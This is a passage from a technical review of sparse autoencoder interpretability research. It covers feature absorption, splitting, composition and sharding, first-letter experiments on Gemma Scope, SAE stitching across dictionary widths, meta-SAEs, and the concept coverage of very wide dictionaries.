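A dictionary with one latent per concept reconstructs these vectors perfectly. The dog latent fires on 5% of tokens and the labrador latent on 1%, so an average of 0.06 latents are active per token. With absorption, the labrador latent writes $v_d + v_l$ by itself and the dog latent does not fire on labradors. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average falls to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

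Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that a dictionary can move from one arrangement to the other without any reconstruction error on the way. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and set the encoder rows $w$ and decoder columns $d$ to

$$w_{dog} = v_d - \delta v_l \qquad d_{dog} = v_d$$

$$w_{lab} = v_l \qquad d_{lab} = v_l + \delta v_d$$

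On a labrador token, the dog latent's activation is $1-\delta$ and the labrador latent's is 1. Together they write

$$(1-\delta)\,v_d + (v_l + \delta v_d) = v_d + v_l$$

which is correct for every $\delta$. The average sum of the two activations is

$$0.04 + 0.01\,(2-\delta)$$

Many earlier SAEs penalise this sum (the L1 penalty). The sum falls steadily from 0.06 to 0.05 as $\delta$ grows, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in the first Gemma Scope, does not fall until the dog latent becomes inactive. With JumpReLU, this happens before full absorption, once $1-\delta$ drops below the latent's threshold.

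*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cautions that the derivation covers only this one family of dictionaries and does not fix the length of the decoder columns. That length affects the L1 penalty somewhat. If every column must have length 1, the absorbing labrador latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to write $v_d + v_l$, and the total becomes about 0.054. This is still below 0.06, but the reduction from absorption is only about 60% as large.

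Small SAEs trained on artificial data behave as the derivation predicts. Chanin and colleagues generated vectors from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general latent stopped firing on examples with both. Some absorption occurred even without a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired on examples with both, but with a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.00, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption.

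Absorption also appeared in a variant of TopK, which has no sparsity penalty. TopK limits the number of active latents, so turning off a general latent lets another one activate, which lowers the reconstruction error. The TopK dictionaries of Llama Scope therefore have no built-in protection against absorption.

### Combinations of independent concepts

Sparsity can favour fragments even when neither of two concepts contains the other. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) cites Till's 2024 argument that an SAE with enough latents should represent combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

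Suppose every description of a coloured shape combines one of ten colours with one of ten shapes. A dictionary can represent the colours and shapes separately with 20 latents, two of which fire on each description. It could instead have 100 latents, one for each pair, such as "red square" or "blue circle", and only one would fire at a time. If descriptions of coloured shapes make up 5% of tokens, this composition halves their contribution to L0, from 0.10 to 0.05. Adding ten sizes would raise the totals to 30 latents for the separate attributes and 1,000 for the combinations.

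The 80 extra latents don't increase the sparsity penalty, but the dictionary's width is fixed, so they leave fewer latents for other concepts. With room for only 60 latents, a likely compromise is to keep the 20 general ones and add one for each of the 40 most common pairs. If "red square" is one of those pairs, the "red" and "square" latents can both stay inactive on red squares, which is another example of absorption.

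If colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the decoder columns for "red square" and "red circle" have a cosine of only 0.5, so a search for similar columns might not reveal that the pairs share parts. Both labels would be accurate, and neither would look like a duplicate. The inventory would list 100 items where 20 would describe the same inputs. Meta-SAEs, which break decoder columns into shared parts, are one way to look for such combinations.

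### When an optimal dictionary can hold a hierarchy

Dorrell's theory explains why both splitting and absorption occur. It covers dictionaries that minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty, with decoder columns of length 1. It leaves out the encoder, so activations can take any non-negative values. At a minimum of this loss, no small change to the activations can lower it, and this limits which latents can coexist.

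For two latents $i$ and $j$, the restriction has a simple form. Let $z_j(t)$ be the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ and $m_j$ its average over all tokens. Rescale the activation to $z_j(t)/m_j - 1$, which equals $-1$ whenever the latent is off. Then

$$\min_{t:\,z_i(t)=0}\left(\frac{z_j(t)}{m_j}-1\right) \;\le\; -\cos(d_i,d_j) \;\le\; \max_{t:\,z_i(t)=0}\left(\frac{z_j(t)}{m_j}-1\right)$$

In words, the range that latent $j$ covers while latent $i$ is off must include the negative of their decoder cosine.

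Let $i$ be the dog latent and $j$ the labrador latent, and assume there is no absorption. The labrador latent is off on every token where the dog latent is off, so both ends of the range are $-1$. The cosine must then be exactly 1, so the two latents write the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain distinct latents for "dog" and "labrador" if the labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does.

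Either of two changes makes the latents acceptable. Splitting replaces the dog latent with separate latents for labradors, poodles and other breeds. Absorption keeps the labrador latent and turns the dog latent into one for dogs other than labradors. In both cases, only one of the latents fires at a time. The labrador latent now fires on 1% of tokens while the other is off, and its rescaled activation there reaches 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The range from −1 to 99 allows any cosine. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one fragment is a leftover category.

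The condition depends only on the ends of the range, so it is easy to satisfy when a hierarchy has exceptions. One token on which the labrador latent fires at normal strength without the dog latent would extend the range to 99, even without absorption. Dorrell tested an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small on the kind of text it was trained on and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that the latents rarely overlap, because a pair can fire together nearly all the time and still satisfy the condition.

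The test does fail on some unfamiliar text, with violations on French and German Wikipedia and computer code, though not on English Wikipedia. On French text, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active wherever a grammatical latent was. On the English training text, neither latent was active everywhere the other was. Whether one latent looks like a fragment of another can therefore depend on the text, as matches between dictionaries did in the comparison of stories about animals and families.

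In this theory, splitting has no natural stopping point. If two perpendicular latents each fire with an activation of 1 on a token, a single latent pointing in their combined direction could represent the token with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of a total of 2. With unlimited width, the best dictionary would therefore have a separate latent for every direction in which the data lie, measured from the decoder's bias. Real dictionaries have far too few latents to reach this limit, but the result undermines the idea that a wide enough dictionary would settle on the true list of concepts.

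The encoder also limits how a dictionary can split a concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask which sets a group of ReLU latents can pick out by all firing together. The region where they all fire is always convex, so if they all fire on two activations, they also all fire on any activation between those two. If some activations for other dogs lie between those for labradors, no group of ReLU latents can cover all labradors and exclude the other dogs, however wide the dictionary is. It may therefore be impossible to split a broad concept the way a person would.

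Nonnegative activations can also split one variable between two latents. Sun and colleagues (2025), cited by Dorrell, found latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite decoder columns. One latent in each pair represents a variable when its value is above a middle value, and the other represents it when its value is below. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative activations. Dorrell shows that, with a very small sparsity penalty, an optimal dictionary uses one latent for a variable that is active less than half the time and two for one that is active more often. A search for the most similar decoder columns would miss these pairs because their cosine similarity is close to −1.

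### First letters in Gemma Scope

To measure splitting and absorption in a real model, researchers need a concept whose cases they can list. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, then a word whose first letter it had to supply, and recorded the residual stream at that last word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation vector. They then compared the probes with latents in Gemma Scope's 16k and 65k residual-stream dictionaries.

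Most letters had one or two latents that clearly aligned with the probe, but no dictionary matched the probes' accuracy. Chanin and colleagues measured each latent's precision (the share of its firings that are on the right letter), its recall (the share of the letter's tokens on which it fires) and F1, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1. In dictionaries with a low L0, the letter latents had high precision but missed many of their letter's tokens. In those with a high L0, they fired on more of these tokens but also on other letters. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z, however, did best at the lowest L0.

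One reason for low recall is that several latents share a letter. To find such splits, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing. They trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that favours few large weights, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on only those. They then increased $k$ one step at a time, up to 15, and counted the added latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold by inspecting examples, and report that any value between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

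In the 16k dictionary at layer 0 with an L0 of 105, the letter L is split between two latents. Latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L". Going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, F1 hardly changed after the first latent.

The L latents may be an example of composition. A dictionary needs 28 latents to represent 26 letters and two cases separately, and 52 to represent every pair. With pairs, only one latent has to be active per token instead of two. Composition would therefore fit the finding that the average number of splits per letter increased as L0 fell. Chanin and colleagues don't consider the split a problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and the distinction is useful for some purposes. Someone making an inventory could count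 them as two fragments of "starts with L" or as two correct entries.

The test misses small fragments, such as those absorption produces. If fifty latents each covered one common word beginning with S, none would be likely to raise F1 by 0.03, so the test would detect no split.

### The word that the S latent misses

In the 16k dictionary at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on the token "short", although the probe classifies the token correctly and the model can name its first letter. Instead, latent 1085 fires, which Chanin and colleagues describe as responding to variations of the word "short", based on its Neuronpedia page.

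Latent 1085's decoder column has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the tokens that activate it, so both add roughly the same amount of the S direction to the stream.

To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero on the token "short" and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. They then took the S component out of latent 1085's column and repeated the test. Removing the altered latent no longer had a significant effect, so the S component was responsible for the drop.

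Labels based on the strongest examples would hide how the starting-letter concept is divided between these two latents. The label "the word 'short'" would accurately describe when latent 1085 fires but omit that its output also encodes the starting letter. "Words starting with S" would describe nearly all of latent 6510's firings but would not show which of these words it misses.

### How common absorption is

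Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a general measure. For each letter, they found the main latent or, if the letter was split, the main latents. They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired, taking a random 200 if there were more. On each token, they estimated the effect of removing each active latent. They counted the token as a case of absorption if the largest effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and the latent responsible had a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

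The average absorption rate rose with width and sparsity, reaching about 0.35 according to the survey by Shi and colleagues. At that rate, the main latents miss roughly a third of the tokens whose first letter the model clearly represents, and a more specific latent supplies the letter instead. Rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in their own SAEs, including TopK SAEs, trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

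These rates are probably underestimates for this task. The measure leaves out cases where several latents absorb the letter together or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working at around layer 18, because by then attention has moved the letter information from the word's position to the position where the model answers. Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of how often the measure counts absorption where there is none, which would make the rates too high.

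It is less clear how far the result applies to other concepts. The word "short" always starts with S, so the word and the letter form a perfect hierarchy, which is the best condition for absorption. Topics such as law or medicine have looser boundaries, so partial absorption seems more likely there, and this measure would not detect it.

Absorption also makes latents harder to match across layers. If word latents absorb 35% of the S latent's squared activation at the next layer, its similarity to the S latent at the previous layer falls to $\sqrt{0.65}$, or about 0.81. This is below the 0.95 threshold used by Balcells and colleagues, so it would be classed as a new latent.

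The results of an editing experiment by Chanin and colleagues fit this account. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and activated the latent for a randomly chosen letter. This worked better with the 16k dictionaries than with the 65k ones, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. Some tokens switched letters completely, while others did not change at all. Absorption would explain the tokens that didn't change, since setting a letter's latent to zero has no effect on a word where it was already inactive.

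Absorption need not give a dictionary more latents than concepts. "Starts with S" and "short" are two concepts, and the dictionary has two latents for them. But far more latents may help represent "starts with S" than the one or two that a search by label would find.

### Ten latents for one position

Some fragments have no recognisable meaning. Shi and colleagues report a result by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Whether that name comes first or second is an attribute with only two values, but it was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts, the sets barely overlapped, and the latents had no evident meaning.

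An inventory of this dictionary would have ten or more entries for a single yes-or-no fact. The labels would probably not show that these entries are related, because an explainer given a few prompts with no evident theme would describe whatever they happen to share. Shi and colleagues found no study testing whether the ten latents have separate roles in the model.

Makelov and colleagues also showed that the loss alone can cause such splits. Their data came from two clusters in 100 dimensions, each with random variation that was the same in every direction, so there were two underlying features and no finer structure. For sparsity penalty weights up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary with two latents. The extra latents can each lie closer to some of the data, which reduces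 the error without requiring more active latents. So a dictionary can split a concept into narrow latents whether or not the model makes the same distinctions.

### Feature sharding

The latents for position are hard to recognise as related because they fire on different prompts. If they wrote in the same direction, comparing their decoder columns would show the relationship. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) uses the term "feature sharding" for latents that have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoders, and that fire in different contexts.

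Zhang and Wang use colour as an example. A dictionary might split the concept across several latents that all write the same colour direction, each in a different grammatical role or type of text. Only one fires at a time, so this sharding doesn't increase the sparsity penalty or worsen the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang suggest that training methods which penalise unused latents may even encourage sharding, because it keeps more of the dictionary active.

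One study evaluated more than 600 SAEs from seven families, mostly on small models. To measure redundancy, it removed latents that never fired in the sample, then linked each pair of latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7. It also ranked latents by dominance, the share of a token's total activation that comes from the latent, averaged over tokens.

Links were concentrated among the most dominant quarter of the latents. In the median SAE, a latent in this group had 1.64 times as many links as the average active latent (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74). The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs, and the concentration held for cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.9. In ordinary ReLU SAEs, an average of 20.5 of the 100 most dominant latents had links, and the average number of linked pairs among the 100 was 296. Twenty latents can form at most 190 pairs, so the average must come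 largely from a minority of SAEs with very many links.

In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation on a typical token, even though the dictionaries have thousands of latents. Dominant latents also have slightly less reliable explanations. Zhang and Wang gave a language model a latent's explanation and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly the latent fired on them. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. A reader who looks only at the most active latents will also find more redundancy than average.

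The encoders of linked latents support the idea that these latents respond to different contexts. The average encoder cosine was 0.43 among linked pairs in the dominant quarter and 0.66 among those elsewhere. But different encoder rows don't prove that two latents fire on different tokens, so Zhang and Wang also measured the firing directly.

### Two latents for determiners

They examined one pair in detail, from a TopK dictionary of 65,536 latents trained on Pythia-160M. Latent 41902 fires on the definite article, "the". Latent 46571 fires on possessive forms such as "whose" and the ending "'s". The measurements were:

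| Measure | Latent 41902 | Latent 46571 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on | definite articles | possessives |
| Number of firings | 316 | 57 |
| Firings shared with the other latent | 7 | 7 |
| Average change in the target word's score | +0.556 | +0.611 |
| Prompts on which the score rose | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The two latents have a decoder cosine of 0.74 and an encoder cosine of 0.21. They almost never fire together, with seven shared firings and a Jaccard similarity of 7/366, or 0.019.

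For the last two rows of the table, Zhang and Wang added a vector of the same length along each latent's decoder direction, at positions where neither latent was active. Both vectors raised the score of the one target word they tracked, "aim", by similar amounts, and the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Control pairs with similar firing rates but less similar decoder columns had a clearly smaller effect.

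This is good evidence that the latents affect the model's output similarly, at least for this word, but it is less clear that they are duplicates. "The" and "whose" both tend to come before a noun, so both directions could raise the score of a noun like "aim" while differing in their effects on other words. A cosine of 0.74 also leaves about 45% of each column's squared length orthogonal to the other column.

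### How many similar columns are shards

Of the pairs with aligned decoder columns, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, as expected under sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent's firings lay largely within the other's. The remaining 63% fit neither pattern. Aligned columns are therefore poor evidence of either sharding or duplication without data on where the latents fire.

Even separate firing and a cosine above 0.7 don't prove sharding. In the labrador example, full absorption gives the labrador latent the column $v_d + v_l$, which has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with the dog latent's column. The two latents never fire together, so they look like two shards. Comparing their effects would distinguish them from shards, because the labrador latent also makes the model more likely to write about labradors. A cut-off of 0.7 would also miss clear cases of absorption in Gemma Scope,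 such as latent 1085, which has a cosine of 0.12 with the S direction.

The redundancy figures don't directly apply to Gemma Scope. The Gemma 2 2B dictionaries in Zhang and Wang's main benchmark come from SAEBench, a set of SAEs made for comparing training methods, and from a related collection. Zhang and Wang also tested explanations on larger models, including Gemma 2 9B, but caution that this doesn't show the redundancy result holds for those models. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. In the main benchmark's JumpReLU dictionaries, explanations did not differ significantly between dominant and other latents, possibly because those dictionaries had a high L0. The first-letter results are more direct evidence about fragments in Gemma Scope.

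To tell the four patterns apart, one needs both the firing and the decoder columns:

| Pattern | Example | Firing | Decoder columns | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | lowercase "l" and capital "L" | mostly separate; together the fragments cover the broad concept | usually share a component for the broad concept | several entries for one broad concept, or one for each narrower concept |
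| Absorption | "starts with S" and "short" | the general latent is silent, or weak, where the specific one fires | the specific column includes some of the general direction; the cosine can be low | often no extra entries, but the general label covers more cases than its latent does |
| Composition | "red square" and "red circle" | one combination at a time | combinations with a common part are moderately similar, 0.5 in the example | grows with the product of the attributes: 100 entries instead of 20 |
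| Sharding | "the" and "whose" | largely separate contexts | nearly the same direction, 0.74 in the example | one extra entry for each additional shard, if the shared direction is the concept |

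## What a wider dictionary adds

Splitting, absorption and composition all use up latents, so a dictionary with twice as many latents may cover far fewer than twice as many concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the MLP block of a one-layer language model. For example, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits, and a larger one had three. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, summarise the three as firing on letters, on digits and on encoded ASCII (ordinary text characters) within base64.

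The larger dictionary therefore has two more entries for base64. They separate letters from digits, which the smaller dictionary's single base64 latent did not, but they add no new subject. Other latents in a larger dictionary may represent things that the smaller one missed. How much width inflates a count of concepts depends on how many of the added latents split a known concept and how many represent a new one.

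### The series of widths in Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries for studying what a wider dictionary adds, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of the 9B model. The width doubles at each step from $2^{14}$ (16,384) to $2^{19}$ (524,288) latents, with matching sparsity penalties throughout. They exclude the million-latent dictionaries at these layers, which they trained with a different range of penalties. The narrowest dictionaries in the series were trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, so a comparison of 16k with 32k also reflects longer training.

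Lieberum and colleagues counted how often each latent fired on 20,000 passages of 1,024 tokens at layer 20 of the 9B model. As width increased, most latents fired less often, but there was still a cluster that fired extremely often.

Most of this shift is arithmetic, because a dictionary's average firing rate is its L0 divided by its width. The dictionaries in this comparison have an L0 of about 50, so the average latent fires on about one token in 330 at the narrowest width and one in 10,500 at the widest. The average would fall by the same amount whether the extra latents were fragments of old concepts or rare new ones. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that wide dictionaries use some of their capacity to represent frequent combinations of features that narrower ones already have.

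### Stitching two dictionaries together

To separate the two kinds of latent, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. They trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304 latents.

The method first compares each latent in the wider dictionary with every latent in the narrower one and keeps the highest decoder cosine:

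$$s_i = \max_j \cos\left(d_i^{\text{wide}},\, d_j^{\text{narrow}}\right)$$

If $s_i$ is below a threshold $\theta$, latent $i$ is "novel". Otherwise it is a "reconstruction latent", which represents much the same information as a latent in the narrower dictionary. Latents with similar decoder columns need not fire similarly, but for the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variance in activation similarity among pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

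To choose the threshold, Leask and colleagues inserted latents into the narrower dictionary one at a time, without retraining it, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Let $e$ be the part of the activation vector that the narrower dictionary fails to reconstruct. Inserting a latent with activation $f$ and a decoder column $d$ of length 1 changes the squared error by

$$\lVert e - f d \rVert_2^2 - \lVert e \rVert_2^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(e \cdot d)$$

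Inserting the new latent reduces the error only if $e \cdot d > f/2$, meaning that the narrower dictionary's reconstruction lacks more than half of what the latent writes. If the reconstruction already contains most of it, inserting the latent duplicates that contribution and the error rises.

In the 1,536-latent dictionary, latent 1290 fires on "with" and is a clear duplicate, since it has a cosine of 0.99 with a latent in the 768-latent dictionary. Latent 903 fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have cosines of only about 0.3. The narrower dictionary's error rises from 2.70 on other inputs to 3.29 when latent 903 is active, while the wider dictionary's error rises only from 2.23 to 2.52, so the narrower dictionary seems to lack something needed to represent "make sure".

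Latents with a best cosine below 0.7 mostly reduced the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. An earlier account of the work, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024), describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary but notes that it is close to $1/\sqrt{2}$. The same number follows from a simple case in which the narrower dictionary can represent the new latent's direction only through its nearest latent, at cosine $c$. At best, this leaves a squared error of $f^2(1-c^2)$, where $f$ is the new latent's activation. Inserting the new latent supplies the missing part but doubles the shared part, leaving an error of $f^2c^2$. The insertion therefore helps only if $c$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

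Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts to avoid this double counting. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents with a cosine above the threshold, then swap each connected group as a unit, removing its narrow latents and inserting its wide ones. Most swaps slightly increase the error but lower L0, because the wider dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could move gradually from one dictionary to the next, up to a width of 12,288.

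Some groups contain one latent from the narrower dictionary and several from the wider one, as in ordinary feature splitting. In others, a latent from the wider dictionary has high cosine similarity with several from the narrower one, which suggests that it represents a combination of them.

### How many of the extra latents are new

In the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) counted as novel because their cosine similarity with every latent in the 768-latent dictionary was below 0.7. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent dictionary has an error 18% lower than the 768-latent one, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

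Random differences between training runs explain only a little of this novelty. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so about 6% would look novel even without a wider dictionary.

Later work often gives a lower share of novel latents than the 43% for the smallest pair of widths. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the stitching result as showing that only a third of latents are novel after a doubling in width. The 2024 post gives a similar figure, 35%, as a general result without tying it to a particular pair of widths, so it need not conflict with the 43%.

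Both percentages are shares of the whole wider dictionary, so they can make the extra latents look more repetitive than they are. The wider dictionary must also represent what the narrower one did, and if it keeps one counterpart for each old latent, at most half of its latents can be novel after a doubling. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents adds 768, and 657 novel latents equal 86% of that increase. A novel share of 35% would equal 70% of the increase. On this calculation, most of the added capacity goes to information that the narrower dictionary lacked.

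However, a latent can add information without representing a new concept. The discussion below the 2024 post describes a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary that splits into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent one. The direction of the weekday latent is close to the average of the day directions. If the seven day directions were perpendicular, each would have a cosine of only 0.38 with their average. Stitching would then class all seven as novel, even though they are fragments of the weekday concept. Inserting them would reduce the error because the weekday latent doesn't distinguish Monday from Tuesday. Real day latents may have higher cosines, but the fragments of a concept that splits into many parts can be classed as novel.

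The post also estimates how many latents remain after merging a series of dictionaries of increasing width. It starts with the smallest dictionary and adds only the novel latents from each larger one, retraining the decoder along the way. The seven dictionaries, from 768 to 49,152 latents, have 97,536 latents in total, and the merged dictionary kept about 40,000 of them, or 41%. It reconstructed the activations better than the single dictionary of 98,304 latents, partly because it had many more latents active per token. A smaller merged dictionary of 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, against 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

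The 40,000 remaining latents still overlap. Adding novel latents from too many widths without retraining the decoder made the reconstruction worse, because the latents shared some directions.

### The same test on Gemma Scope

Leask and colleagues also stitched two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They could again move gradually from the narrower to the wider one, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-2 or on dictionaries they trained themselves. The wider dictionary's error was about 8% lower.

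Latents from the wider dictionary reduced the error mainly when their highest cosine with any latent in the 16k dictionary was below 0.4, compared with a threshold of 0.7 in GPT-2. Latents between 0.4 and 0.7 tended to increase the error. The 16k dictionary must therefore already supply most of what these latents add, even though none of its latents points in nearly the same direction. Several of them together could do this, because a combination of latents can exactly reproduce a direction that has a low cosine with each one.

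Using the GPT-2 threshold on Gemma Scope would therefore overstate how much a wider dictionary adds. Leask and colleagues do not report what share of the 32k latents fell below 0.4, so there is no Gemma Scope figure to compare directly with the GPT-2 shares. Differences between training runs could also matter more at these widths. The 131,000-latent dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared shared a far smaller percentage of their latents than the 94% in the GPT-2 control, although the model, site and matching method differed.

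### Breaking latents into shared parts

If wide dictionaries combine directions that narrower ones represent separately, it should be possible to break their latents down again. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder columns of another SAE. It reconstructs each column $d_i$ from a few shared directions:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_m a_{im}\,u_m$$

Each direction $u_m$ belongs to a "meta-latent", $a_{im}$ is the strength of meta-latent $m$ in latent $i$, and $b$ is a bias. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 columns of a GPT-2 dictionary. On average, four meta-latents are active for each column.

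One latent in this dictionary represents Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE breaks it down into meta-latents that Leask and colleagues summarise as:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

Most of these are broader subjects that a narrow dictionary could cover, and the last is about spelling. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down less tidily into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

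The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the wide dictionary's decoder columns, far more than it would if the columns had little in common. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream. Some of the nearly half of the variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

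Leask and colleagues tested whether the parts were meaningful by giving GPT-4o mini the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The other four options were random latents, so identifying the topic was often enough. Choosing between a latent for Einstein and one for another physicist would be a harder test.

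The meta-latents also resemble the latents of narrow dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE of comparable size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is the best evidence that many latents in the wide dictionary combine directions that a narrower one already has. The combinations can still be useful, because someone searching for Einstein would want an entry for him, which a list with only "scientist", "German" and "famous person" doesn't have.

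### Rarer concepts in wider dictionaries

The clearest evidence that width adds coverage comes from much larger dictionaries. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model.

Both kinds of change appear among the latents examined. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven with finer distinctions, so a search for San Francisco across all three would find 14 entries. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest dictionary, where even the nearest latents seemed unrelated.

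Templeton and colleagues measured coverage more systematically with chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 names from each category. For each name, they gave the model a prompt containing that name and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept.

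Names that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have their own latent. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens).

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
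| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest, but it has only about 12 times as many live latents and covers concepts about 12 times as rare. Nearly 22 million of its latents are dead and would add nothing to an inventory. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce that number.

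Even this dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. The same dictionary has eleven latents for San Francisco. Counting latents may therefore understate the number of concepts in one area and overstate it in another.

However, a dictionary can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A wider dictionary might then add a New York City latent that improves coverage in their test but mostly combines existing directions, much like the Einstein latent in GPT-2. Their test and the meta-SAE can therefore give different results for the same latent, because their test measures whether a reader can find a specific entry, while the meta-SAE measures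 whether the entry's direction has simpler parts. There is a separate dispute over whether the whole or its parts should count as the unit.

If the frequency rule also held for Gemma Scope, a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens would be unlikely to have its own latent in a 16k dictionary and would have about an even chance at 131k. That would be a good reason to include the wider dictionaries in an inventory despite their repeats. The rule comes from one layer of one model, though, and the four categories consist of single words with fairly clear meanings. It is less clear that the rule applies to topics such as "legal disputes".

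### Matryoshka SAEs

With ordinary training, a wider dictionary can lose general concepts as it gains rare ones. Bussmann and colleagues show this with a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", because two latents specific to those names fire instead.

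Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, are meant to prevent this. They put dictionaries of several widths inside one another and train them together. Bussmann and colleagues choose a set of sizes $\mathcal{M}$ and require the first $m$ latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves for each size $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\lVert x - \left(b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i\right) \right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

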